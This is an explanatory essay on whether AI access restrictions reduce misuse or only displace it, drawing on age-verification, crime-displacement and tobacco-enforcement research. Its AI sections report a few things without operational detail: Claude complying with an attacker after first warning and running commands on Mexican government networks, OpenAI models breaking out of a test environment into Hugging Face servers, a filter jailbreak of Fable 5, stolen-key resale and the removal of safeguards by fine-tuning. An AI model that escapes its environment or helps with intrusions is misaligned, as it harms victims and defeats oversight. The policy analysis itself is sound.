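# Do restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities reduce misuse or displace it?

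## What an access restriction does and where blocked users can go

An access restriction is a rule or technical barrier that denies a product or capability to some users while others keep it. Age limits on tobacco and alcohol are familiar examples. AI companies now restrict access by training their models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, closing accounts, and reserving some capabilities, chiefly in hacking and biology, for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Some blocked users give up. Others get what they wanted another way, and to that extent the restriction has only moved the misuse. Whether a restriction is worth the burden it places on everyone else depends largely on what share of blocked users give up.

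In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. One of the draft plan's six parts involved using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user returned at the end of October and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, with five of the six parts intact.

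OpenAI does not establish who or what finished the plan. The user's other reports mention hundreds of human operators, as well as Chinese models running on the operation's own machines. One account that posted the campaign's cartoons had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, apparently with another company's model. The operators may therefore have switched to another model or done the work by hand. The refusal seems to have delayed them by a couple of weeks at most. The campaign drew little attention (the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views), but OpenAI attributes the reach of such operations mainly to the popularity of the accounts that post the material, so there is little reason to credit the refusal for the campaign's failure.

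### How people reach an AI model

Where a blocked user can go depends on how developers distribute their AI models. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a program that runs on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests through a website, an app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests and get answers back. The provider can log each request, decline it, or close the account behind it.

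An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can undo such a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot force a later fix on people who already have the old version.

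Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They include training that teaches the model to refuse, filters that check requests and answers, monitoring of accounts over time, and bans. The provider of a hosted model controls all of these. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards built in through training, and can remove them by training the model a little further on harmful examples.

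A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours rather than one narrow behaviour. An intermediary is a person or service that passes on access to someone who could not get it directly. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in which thieves collect paying customers' API keys (the passwords their software uses) and brokers resell them.

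Verified access means giving a restricted capability only to users who have passed a check on their identity and purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, went to a small group of security organisations. When a filter on Fable catches a request, an older, weaker Claude model answers it and the user gets a notice, so the restriction reduces the quality of help rather than cutting it off. For the November 2026 versions, organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

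### Four things a blocked user can do

| Outcome | With a cigarette | With an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Abstention**: giving up the activity because of the restriction | A shop turns away a 17-year-old, who never takes up smoking | A chatbot declines to write a phishing email and the user drops the idea |
| **Bypass**: reaching the restricted product itself by getting round the barrier | The 17-year-old shows a false ID, or an older friend buys the packet | The user finds a jailbreak, or buys a stolen account on the same service |
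| **Substitution**: turning to another supplier or product that the restriction does not cover | The 17-year-old finds an unlicensed seller who never asks anyone's age | The user downloads an open-weight model and asks that |
| **Delay**: getting the same thing later | The 17-year-old waits until the legal age and then starts | The user waits until an open-weight model can do the task |

Displacement is the part of the blocked use that continues, through either bypass or substitution. The ease of substitution depends heavily on coverage, the share of all use that passes through suppliers who apply the restriction. For example, a shop that restricts cigarette sales has almost no effect on smoking if the other shops in town don't.

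Delay is hard to place in this scheme because it looks like abstention while the user waits and like displacement afterwards. Its value depends on what happens during the wait. The teenager may lose interest, and the software company may fix the flaw that the attacker wanted to exploit. With AI, the wait lasts as long as the capability lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in a restricted model and appearing in an open-weight one.

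Blocked users who abstain from using AI may still carry out the harm without it. Someone who gives up on the chatbot and writes the phishing email by hand is still committing fraud. The Takaichi plan is another example if Chinese officials wrote the rest of it themselves, because the refusal took AI out of one step but the operation continued.

One person can also try several routes. Early in 2026 the Israeli security firm Gambit Security published its findings on a hacker who had broken into Mexican government networks with Claude's help. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reproduces an account in which Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on those networks. The hacker had thus bypassed Claude's restrictions. When Claude got stuck, the hacker also tried substitution, asking ChatGPT questions such as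 how to move from one machine to the next and how likely the victims were to notice. Gambit's researchers told Claims Journal (2026) that ChatGPT supplied additional insights, while OpenAI said its tools had refused. If they did refuse, the substitution failed and the hacker had to rely on Claude.

### Why a restriction can work even though people evade it

A restriction makes a capability harder, riskier or more expensive to use. A user may have to pay for a stolen account or for hardware that can run a large model, spend time looking for a jailbreak that works, have the skill to set up and retrain a downloaded model, or risk a provider noticing and reporting them. People differ in how much of this they will put up with.

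A user will still seek the forbidden help if its value to them, *v*, is greater than *c*, the total cost of the cheapest remaining route, including effort. Before the restriction, *c* was close to zero, so nearly everyone who wanted the help took it. The restriction raises *c* and stops users whose *v* is below the new level, even if everyone could still evade it. With invented numbers, a restriction that makes a working jailbreak take $500 worth of effort stops a bored student who values the result at $20, but not an extortion gang that expects to make $50,000 from it.

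Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants any that remain to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Blocked users usually have several other routes, and *c* is the cost of the cheapest one, including any loss of quality. If a provider makes its own model ten times harder to jailbreak, that does nothing to stop a user who would have downloaded a different model anyway. Likewise, a jailbreak does little damage if it unlocks only what people can get freely elsewhere.

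Something like the second situation arose within days of Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its filters, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, since the US government had just put export controls on Fable 5 over the jailbreak, but comparing it with other models is the right test. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to grade jailbreaks on four points. The first two are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works for. The other two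 roughly describe the burden on users: how much effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone can find out about it.

### How a restriction can backfire

A company that hosts a model can see what its users do with it. OpenAI knows about the Takaichi campaign only because the operator returned and pasted a status report into ChatGPT. That report and others showed investigators a far larger programme against Chinese dissidents. If the October refusal had pushed this person to do everything on a locally run model, OpenAI would have had no reports to read and no account to close.

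A restriction can reduce the total amount of misuse while making what remains harder to see. Users who switch to another supplier may also be hard to bring back. Setting up an open-weight model takes effort once, and each request after that takes very little, including requests the user would have dropped after a hosted service refused them. The new supplier may have no limits at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show that refusals by hosted services drove people to those tools, since some may have started there, but it does show that misuse can concentrate in a part of the market without oversight. Similarly, a teenager who is refused cigarettes at a corner shop may find an illegal seller who also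 supplies other things.

### Two views of restrictions on AI

One view is that restrictions remove casual misuse and give defenders time. Many people who try something harmful have little skill or patience and give up when refused. Bengio and colleagues say that even with open-weight models, taking a model down from a hosting site is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy. As an example of giving defenders time, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model in April 2026 only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers, who could look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

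Supporters of this view can also cite Anthropic's review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, every case involved the company's less capable models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable was on general release for only about two months of the period and a company can report only the misuse it detects. The attackers in the review also did considerable damage with the weaker models.

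The opposing view is that restrictions burden legitimate users while determined misusers go elsewhere. A request to find a security hole in code looks much the same from an attacker as from the engineer who maintains the code, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the engineer too. Anthropic concedes a fair amount of this. Its filters on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but they caught most requests about biology and chemistry. The stricter filter it added after the Amazon jailbreak flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The export controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users for more than two weeks.

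Restrictions can block defenders too. When OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, the response team used models running on its own machines. The outside AI service it had relied on could not handle the workload or would not do the tasks, according to the blog rud.is, which does not make clear how much of the trouble was refusal. Attackers can download the same open-weight models. According to Lawfare, these models cannot yet run a fully automated hacking campaign on request, but they already speed up the work of experts, who are presumably the people a restriction most needs to stop.

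These views conflict less over facts than it might seem. Someone can believe that a refusal stops nine misusers out of ten and still think it pointless if the tenth does nearly all the harm. The other disagreement is over how good the substitutes are. The trade in stolen API keys is some evidence that attackers find them inferior, since attackers pay brokers for access to Claude when they could download an open model for free. But a stolen key also provides computing power at someone else's expense and hides the attack behind the owner's name, so attackers might want keys even if the open models were equally good.

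### Why age limits are useful evidence

Nobody has run an experiment that would settle whether restricting access to AI capabilities reduces misuse or displaces it. Providers tend to change their safeguards for all users at once, which leaves no comparison group, and people who misuse models don't tell researchers what they did after a refusal.

Age limits come much closer to an experiment. American states lowered their drinking ages and then raised them again during the 1970s and 1980s. Cities and states raised the tobacco age to 21 at different dates before the federal government did so nationwide in 2019. Researchers have therefore spent decades comparing young people under different rules in the same year, or people just below the limit with people just above it. They have also studied displacement by asking teenagers where they get cigarettes and alcohol, whereas it is hard to survey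 hackers about where they go when a restriction blocks them.

Age limits on cigarettes are an imperfect comparison for access restrictions on AI. An age limit mainly protects the buyer, and it does a great deal of good if it stops half of all underage smoking, whereas a single success at the gravest misuses of AI could be a disaster. Most teenagers who want a cigarette also have far less money and persistence than a state-backed hacking team, so they are more like casual misusers. And a jailbreak or a set of model weights can be shared any number of times, while an older friend who hands over a packet of cigarettes has one fewer to give.

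## How displacement is measured, with online age checks as the worked case

How much a restriction prevents depends on coverage, bypass and substitution. From here on, *c* is coverage (not cost), *v* is the share of covered use that continues through bypass (not a user's valuation), and *s* is the further share that continues through substitution.

Suppose people spend 100 hours on some activity before the restriction. It touches only 100*c* of those hours, and the other 100(1 − *c*) carry on as before. Of the hours it touches, 100*cv* survive through bypass and 100*cs* move to uncovered suppliers. The rest end. As a share of the original total, the fall in use is therefore

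*c*(1 − *v* − *s*).

A restriction that covers half of all use can prevent at most half of it. Wider coverage also makes it harder for users to switch to uncovered alternatives, so raising coverage from 50% to 90% may prevent much more than 1.8 times as much use.

This accounting is true by definition, but the numbers are hard to find because whoever imposes a restriction usually has figures only for the suppliers who apply it.

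### Blocked adult websites

American pornography laws have produced unusually good figures for all three quantities. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech parent company, ignored the laws. People could get round Pornhub's block with a VPN (virtual private network), which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that a user in Texas can appear to be in Canada.

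Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed about 550,000 US internet users between 2022 and 2024. The records came from Comscore, which recruits people to install tracking software on their computers and phones. To measure bypass of age checks, the researchers needed location data that a VPN could not change. Comscore locates each device from what it knows about the owner rather than from the internet connection, so a Texan who turns on a VPN still counts as a Texan.

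The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. Suppose weekly use falls from 100 minutes to 80 in a state with a new block, and from 100 to 95 in a state without one. The five-minute fall in the state without a block presumably reflects something that happened everywhere, such as better weather, so researchers attribute only the other 15 minutes to the block. The method assumes that the two states would have followed the same trend if neither had a block. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the states followed similar trends beforehand, and in this case they roughly did. Studies of raising the minimum age for buying tobacco use the same design.

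Because the states acted at different times, Brown and colleagues built a separate comparison for each one. They compared devices in that state with devices in states that had no block during the same period, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after. They then pooled the comparisons. This avoids the known error of using a state that already had a block as the untreated comparison for a state that has just introduced one.

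The results for the 25 most popular adult sites look like this:

| What happened to the original viewing time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | 50 |
| It stayed on complying sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| It moved from complying to noncomplying sites | 0.49 | 10 |
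| It ended | 0.49 | 10 |

So *c* is 0.5. Of the 50 covered hours, 30 continued through bypass (*v* = 0.6) and 10 through substitution (*s* = 0.2). Use falls by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1, or 10%.

Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, but viewing time across every adult site in the data fell by 8%, so measuring Pornhub alone would have greatly overstated the reduction. Nearly all the substitution went to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers also tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no noticeable shift to them. The fall in total viewing time was larger in the second month than in the first, so viewing did not recover as people learned about VPNs, at least not within eight weeks.

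### How far to trust the 10%

The total is more reliable than the split between bypass and the rest. Comscore doesn't record whether someone is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained on complying sites as bypass. That is reasonable for Pornhub, where almost nobody could get in legally. But about two-fifths of the covered time was on other complying sites, some of which admit adults who pass an age check, and any time those adults spent there was wrongly counted as bypass.

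The researchers consider such cases unimportant because Pornhub accounts for "the vast majority" of time on complying sites, but its share was only 59% by their own figures, and more than half of the time they count as bypass was on the other sites. On Pornhub alone, 46% of viewing time survived, compared with 59% across all complying sites. They also classified sites partly by checking whether the content was still accessible in May 2026, more than a year after the browsing records end. If a site began to comply late, it would look as if all its visitors had found a way round the restrictions. The true *v* may well be below 0.6. These problems don't affect the 10% fall, which comes from comparing total viewing time.

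It is uncertain how well the 10% fall in use applies to people outside the panel. The panel contains only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children, and the indirect evidence on children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in households without. The tracking software also misses private browsing windows, although private browsing doesn't disguise a user's location and so can't get round the block. Desktops and laptops made up 87% of the devices, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. These gaps don't cast much doubt on whether use fell within the panel.

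Some of the time counted as ended may have gone to pornography on social media, which Comscore classifies separately. The estimates for TikTok, Reddit and Twitter/X are imprecise, but together they add up to less than half of the fall.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws through Google searches. They used a synthetic control, a relative of difference-in-differences that combines several states without the law into one comparison state whose past closely matches that of the state with the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, while searches for a large noncomplying rival were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs 23.6%.

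These figures show which way people moved, but nobody can put them into the formula, because Google Trends reports a search's relative popularity and not the number of searches. If the complying site started with 1,000 searches and its rival with 500, the complying site lost 510 and the rival gained only about 240. If both started with 1,000, the rival gained nearly as many as the complying site lost. The VPN figure is even harder to use, because someone who searches for a VPN once can use it for years. Google may also place a VPN user in another state, which makes searches in the home state appear to fall further than they did. Lang and colleagues conclude that overall consumption probably fell, which agrees with the browsing records.

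### Australia's social media age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule took effect and again three months after. According to its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children can use several of the platforms without logging in, or borrow an account from a parent or sibling. The share with accounts fell by about a fifth and the share using the platforms by about a twentieth, so account figures alone would overstate the drop in use.

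Most of these children had little need to evade the age checks. The most common reason they gave for still having an account, at 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said the platform had misjudged their age. Some took active steps, and 37.1% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over, but fewer used VPNs.

A platform that never asks users their age is not applying the restriction, even if the law covers it. Basing *c* on the official list of platforms would therefore set it too high, and all the children using these platforms would be counted as having bypassed the restriction. That would suggest a need for better defences against VPNs, when the platforms had often not started checking ages.

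There were signs of substitution too. The share of children using Pinterest, which the limit doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. But use of Reddit, which is on the restricted list, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%.

The age limit began on the same day across the country, so no state could serve as a comparison group. The nearest substitute is teenagers too old for the limit. eSafety surveyed some 16-year-olds but left them out of this analysis, whereas a smaller survey, reported by BMJ Group in June 2026, included results for older teenagers. Researchers questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, most of them in New South Wales. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Taken at face value, these figures give a difference-in-differences estimate of an 18-percentage-point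 reduction, twice the raw fall. The researchers were right not to make much of this, because daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, over 85% of under-16s were still on the restricted platforms, and a nine-point change in groups this small could well be chance.

Results also depend on when the survey is done. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying four months after the limit began, but only about 5% at six months. The first version of the paper, *Why Bans Fail*, drew on the four-month survey of 746 teenagers and so had only the higher figure. Teenagers said they would need two-thirds of their peers to comply before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. With compliance far below that level, teenagers who had given up social media had good reason to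 go back. Brown and colleagues stopped measuring after eight weeks, so they would have missed any similar relapse after that.

### Weighting displaced use by harm

An hour of displaced use may do more or less harm than the hour it replaces. Let *h_v* be the harm of an hour of bypassed use, and *h_s* the harm of an hour of substituted use, each relative to an average hour of covered use before the restriction. A value of 1 means no difference, and 2 means twice the harm. If covered and uncovered use were equally harmful per hour to begin with, total harm falls by

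*c*(1 − *v*·*h_v* − *s*·*h_s*).

The result is negative, meaning that the restriction increases harm, when *v*·*h_v* + *s*·*h_s* is greater than 1. Greater coverage makes the gain or loss larger, but does not affect which of the two occurs.

When *v* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, as on the adult sites, and bypassed use is no more harmful than before (*h_v* = 1), the restriction reduces harm only if *h_s* is below 2. If an hour on the noncomplying sites were three times as harmful (*h_s* = 3), the result would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.6) = −0.1, so harm would rise by 10% even though use fell by 10%. These harm weights are invented, since Brown and colleagues take no position on how harmful any of these sites are.

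Sometimes *h* is high only because the people who persist were already the most harmful. Suppose a provider covers the whole market and its refusals stop nine misusers out of ten, but the tenth was responsible for 90% of the harm. Then *v* is 0.1, *h_v* is 9, and harm falls by just 10%. This kind of selection can shrink the benefit almost to nothing, but it can't make it negative, because the people who persist were already doing that harm. A restriction backfires only if it leads some people to do more harm than they would have done without it, which might happen if they find a supplier with no safeguards or carry on where nobody is watching. There is a hint of such unwatched use in Australia, where the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

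Police face the same question when they drive crime out of an area. The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police departments, advises them to measure how much crime moved, how severe it was and how much harm it did. Burglars who turn to armed robbery are committing worse crimes than the ones the police prevented, but if they turn to petty theft, the operation may have been worthwhile even though thefts went up.

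To put such outcomes on one scale, crime researchers multiply the number of each type of offence by a weight. These weights can come from typical prison sentences, estimates of what crimes cost, or surveys of how serious the public thinks they are. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, points out that weighting also multiplies the uncertainty. Preventing ten crimes with a weight of 10 and preventing 25 crimes with a weight of 4 both count as 100 units of harm, but the two estimates have different margins of error. Wheeler advises leaving out any offence, even murder, with fewer than five cases in any area or period under comparison, because a heavy weight doesn't make a tiny sample more informative.

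### What crime research found about displacement

Criminologists have mostly studied displacement on a map, by asking whether crime that leaves one neighbourhood turns up in the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula:

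WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the target area, B the number in the area around it, and C the number in a control area that the police operation shouldn't affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Dividing by C strips out whatever was happening to crime in general. Here is an invented example:

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Expected after, given the trend in the control area |
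| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (A) | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Surrounding (B) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Control (C) | 200 | 160 | – |

The numerator is 50/160 − 50/200 = 0.0625, and the denominator is 40/160 − 100/200 = −0.25. The quotient is −0.25, which means that a quarter of the reduction in the target area was offset by extra burglaries in the surrounding area. The target area had 40 fewer burglaries than expected, and the surrounding area had ten more. Burglaries in the surrounding area stayed at 50, so anyone who looked only at that row would have seen no displacement.

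A score between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a score below −1 means it outweighed the gain. A positive score means crime also fell in the surrounding area, relative to the control, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Cahill applied the measure to five redeveloped public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., looking for displaced crime in rings 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The Milwaukee results were mixed, while crime around the Washington sites tended to fall along with crime inside them.

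For the adult websites, with complying sites as the target and noncomplying sites as the surrounding area, the quotient is about −0.5. Out of every 100 original hours, complying sites lost 20 and noncomplying sites gained ten, so total use fell by 10%. The quotient sounds much better than that because it compares the hours that moved with the hours complying sites lost, leaving out the 50 hours the restriction never touched and the 30 that stayed on complying sites. Cahill warns that the measure can show whether displacement occurred, but not its absolute size.

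Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They concluded that displacement was the exception, and that on average it was smaller than the gains. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluations contained 572 separate checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of these and diffusion in 27%. The 26% is how often researchers saw any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In checks of nearby places, displacement appeared 23% of the time and diffusion 37%.

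Benefits can spread because offenders don't know exactly where a new measure ends and may overestimate its reach. This would appear as a negative *s* in the formula for use. Something similar might happen with AI if a person refused by one chatbot assumes the others will refuse too.

Displacement is limited because moving takes effort, offenders prefer places and methods they know, and many were only taking an easy opportunity. After police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex only because it was an easy way to earn money, and stopped when it became harder. Career criminals and people with an addiction are more likely to find another way.

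This is encouraging for restrictions in general, but I would not apply the 26% figure to software. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets and escape routes, while a Pornhub visitor can switch to XVideos by typing a different address. About 80% of covered viewing time continued in some form. Only 49 of the 572 checks in the crime research looked for a change of method, which is the closest match to a hacker swapping one model for another. Researchers can also miss displacement altogether if offenders move to places that supply no data, or to crimes that few victims report.

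### What it would take to measure AI misuse

To apply the formula to AI, a researcher would need to know the total amount of some kind of misuse before and after a restriction, across hosted models, resold accounts and open-weight models running on private machines. No provider sees all of this. OpenAI can count the accounts it closes and the requests its models refuse, but it can't distinguish a fraudster who gives up from one who downloads an open-weight model, because both just stop sending requests. Providers' misuse reports are therefore closer to the figure for Pornhub alone than to the figure for all adult sites. They also omit successful jailbreaks that nobody notices, which lowers the measured *v*.

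Brown and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by tracking people instead of suppliers. That is much harder with AI because few people write malware, and those who do are unlikely to let a market research company track their computers. By contrast, a third of the devices in the Brown panel visited an adult site at some point. AI providers could pool their records to see whether a banned user reappears at a competitor, but they still couldn't track anyone who switched to a downloaded model.

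Another approach is to count the harm itself, such as money lost to fraud or the number of computers infected with malware. These counts include harm done through any channel, and harm done by people who go back to working by hand. But it is hard to separate the effect of the restriction from everything else that changes the amount of fraud. A provider could help by introducing a restriction in some countries a few months before others, which would allow a difference-in-differences comparison. That comparison still would not fully isolate the effect, because a fraudster in one country can have victims in another.

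The harm weights would need their own evidence. If an open-weight model is less capable than the restricted one, that pushes *h_s* below 1, but the lack of any monitoring pushes it up. Wheeler's warning about small numbers applies to the most serious misuses, such as help with a biological weapon, because the counts before and after a restriction may both be zero whether or not the restriction works. Researchers then have to test instead how much help the restricted model would have given and how much of that help a determined user can still get elsewhere.

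## Enforcing the age limit of 18 for cigarettes

At the start of the 1990s, American teenagers could buy cigarettes in most shops, despite laws against it. In 1992, minors tried to buy them in 93 cities, and an average of 77% of shops sold to them. That year Congress passed the Synar Amendment, which required states to enforce an age limit of 18 or face cuts to their federal grants for drug and alcohol programmes. States began to send decoys (minors working under adult supervision) into shops to ask for cigarettes, and to fine shops that sold them.

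*Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* (DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher, 2009) reports that average compliance, the share of tested shops that refused to sell to minors, rose from 77.2% in 1997 to 87.6% in 2003 across 36 states. Leaflets and training alone had achieved much less. *Preventing Smoking in Young People* (Richardson, Hemsing and colleagues, 2009), which reviewed 20 papers on restricting access, cites a test of "It's the Law", a tobacco industry campaign that reminded shopkeepers of the age limit. In that test, 86% of participating shops were still willing to sell to minors, compared with 88% of other shops, though only seven participating shops were tested.

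So hardly anyone disputes that enforcement made shops refuse more decoys. Researchers fell out over whether fewer teenagers smoked as a result.

### The case that teenagers just went elsewhere

By 2002 some anti-smoking researchers wanted to abandon these programmes altogether. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. When shops refuse to serve teenagers, teenagers get someone else to buy for them, or cadge cigarettes from friends.
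2. Most teenage smokers are experimenters who have smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their lives. It is practically impossible to cut off a supply that small.
3. Stricter enforcement against shops therefore won't help, and there is no level of compliance above which smoking reliably falls.
4. Going after the friends and parents who supply cigarettes would be impractical, would put the blame on children and families, and had no better evidence behind it.

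They concluded that the money should go to measures with a better record, such as cigarette taxes, smoke-free workplaces and media campaigns. They also distrusted enforcement because the tobacco industry strongly supported age limits. Philip Morris, for example, had used its contacts with shopkeepers to get early warning of local anti-smoking proposals.

The evidence for the switch to other buyers came from the national Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asked high school students how they usually got their cigarettes. These are the answers from smokers under 18:

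| Usual source | 1995 | 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought them in a shop | 38.7% | 23.5% |
| Gave someone else money to buy them | 15.8% | 29.9% |

These percentages cover only teenagers who still smoked, so they exclude anyone who quit because of the restriction. If nobody had switched from buying in shops to paying someone else to buy for them, but enough shop customers had quit to bring the shop share down to 23.5%, the share who paid someone else would still have risen to about 20%, because there would have been fewer smokers. The actual rise was much larger, so a good deal of switching presumably did happen. But the survey didn't measure how many teenagers quit, so it can't show whether nearly everyone who stopped buying in shops switched, as the percentages seem to suggest.

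### What the meta-analysis found

*Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) compared communities, using eight suitable studies that covered at least 20 of them. Communities with higher compliance with the age limit did not have less teenage smoking, and smoking did not fall more where compliance rose more. The paper also found no high level of compliance, such as 90%, above which smoking fell.

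They then pooled the five studies that compared communities with and without a programme. The outcome was 30-day smoking, which usually means having smoked at least once in the past month. The pooled estimate was 1.5 percentage points lower in communities with a programme, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 2.9 points higher.

The confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero, so the programmes may have had no effect. It also includes a fall of six percentage points, which would cut the number of teenage smokers by nearly a quarter if 25% of teenagers smoked to begin with. The interval is evidence against the halving of teenage smoking that some uncontrolled studies had reported.

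The five studies were also too imprecise to detect a modest benefit reliably. Judging by the width of the interval, if enforcement cut smoking by three percentage points, an analysis like this would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in four. The words "do not affect" in the paper's title are therefore too strong. In an appraisal, the University of York adds that the standard errors were probably too small, so the interval should probably be even wider. It also notes that Fichtenberg and Glantz searched only one database and never formally tested whether the five studies were similar enough to combine.

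### Were cigarettes ever hard to buy?

Joseph DiFranza, a physician at the University of Massachusetts, has been the main defender of enforcement. He joined the argument in 2002 with a letter, *Is it time to abandon youth access programmes?* He argues that many of the programmes in the studies that found no effect never stopped teenagers from buying cigarettes. If so, studies of those programmes can't show what happens when teenagers are unable to buy them.

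Compliance exceeded 82% in four of the five pooled studies, but it measures how shops treat decoys, who are not much like teenage smokers. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, a review of these inspections, describes the typical decoy as a well-dressed non-smoker following a script. In one English programme, the decoys were under 13 and shops refused every one of them, while 95% of the young smokers in the same community were buying cigarettes from shops at least once a week. In a trial around Boston, far fewer shops sold to decoys, but just as many teenagers went on buying.

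Even in ten Massachusetts communities where shops' compliance with the age limit was 90% or more, teenage smokers said that shops refused them somewhere between "hardly ever" and "sometimes". They knew which shops sold to minors, and many had friends who worked as clerks. Some clerks pretended to check ID for the security camera by looking at a library card.

In terms of the displacement formula, DiFranza argues that coverage (*c*) was much lower than the official figures implied, as it was when Australian social media platforms hadn't started checking ages. His opponents claim that bypass (*v*) was close to 1, so even perfect coverage would achieve little.

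This also explains why some defenders of enforcement expected a threshold. Compliance might have to be extremely high before it made much difference, because a teenager needs only one shop that will sell. If 77% of shops refuse, someone who tries five at random has a 73% chance of finding a seller, and even at 90% compliance the chance is still 41%. With a tip from a friend, it is nearly 100%. The reasoning is sensible, but researchers can't test it properly with decoy figures, because a town with 95% compliance in decoy tests may have plenty of shops that sell to teenagers they know.

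### Evidence for an effect on daily smokers

DiFranza and colleagues later looked for a nationwide effect. They compared the smoking of 16,244 tenth graders, mostly aged 15 to 17, in a 2003 national survey with average compliance in their states over the previous seven years. They adjusted for cigarette prices, age, race, ethnicity, sex and parents' education. Each extra percentage point of compliance was associated with 2% lower odds of smoking daily. Compliance had risen by 10.4 points, so they credited it with a 20.8% reduction in those odds (19% if the 2% is compounded). Higher prices had about twice the effect.

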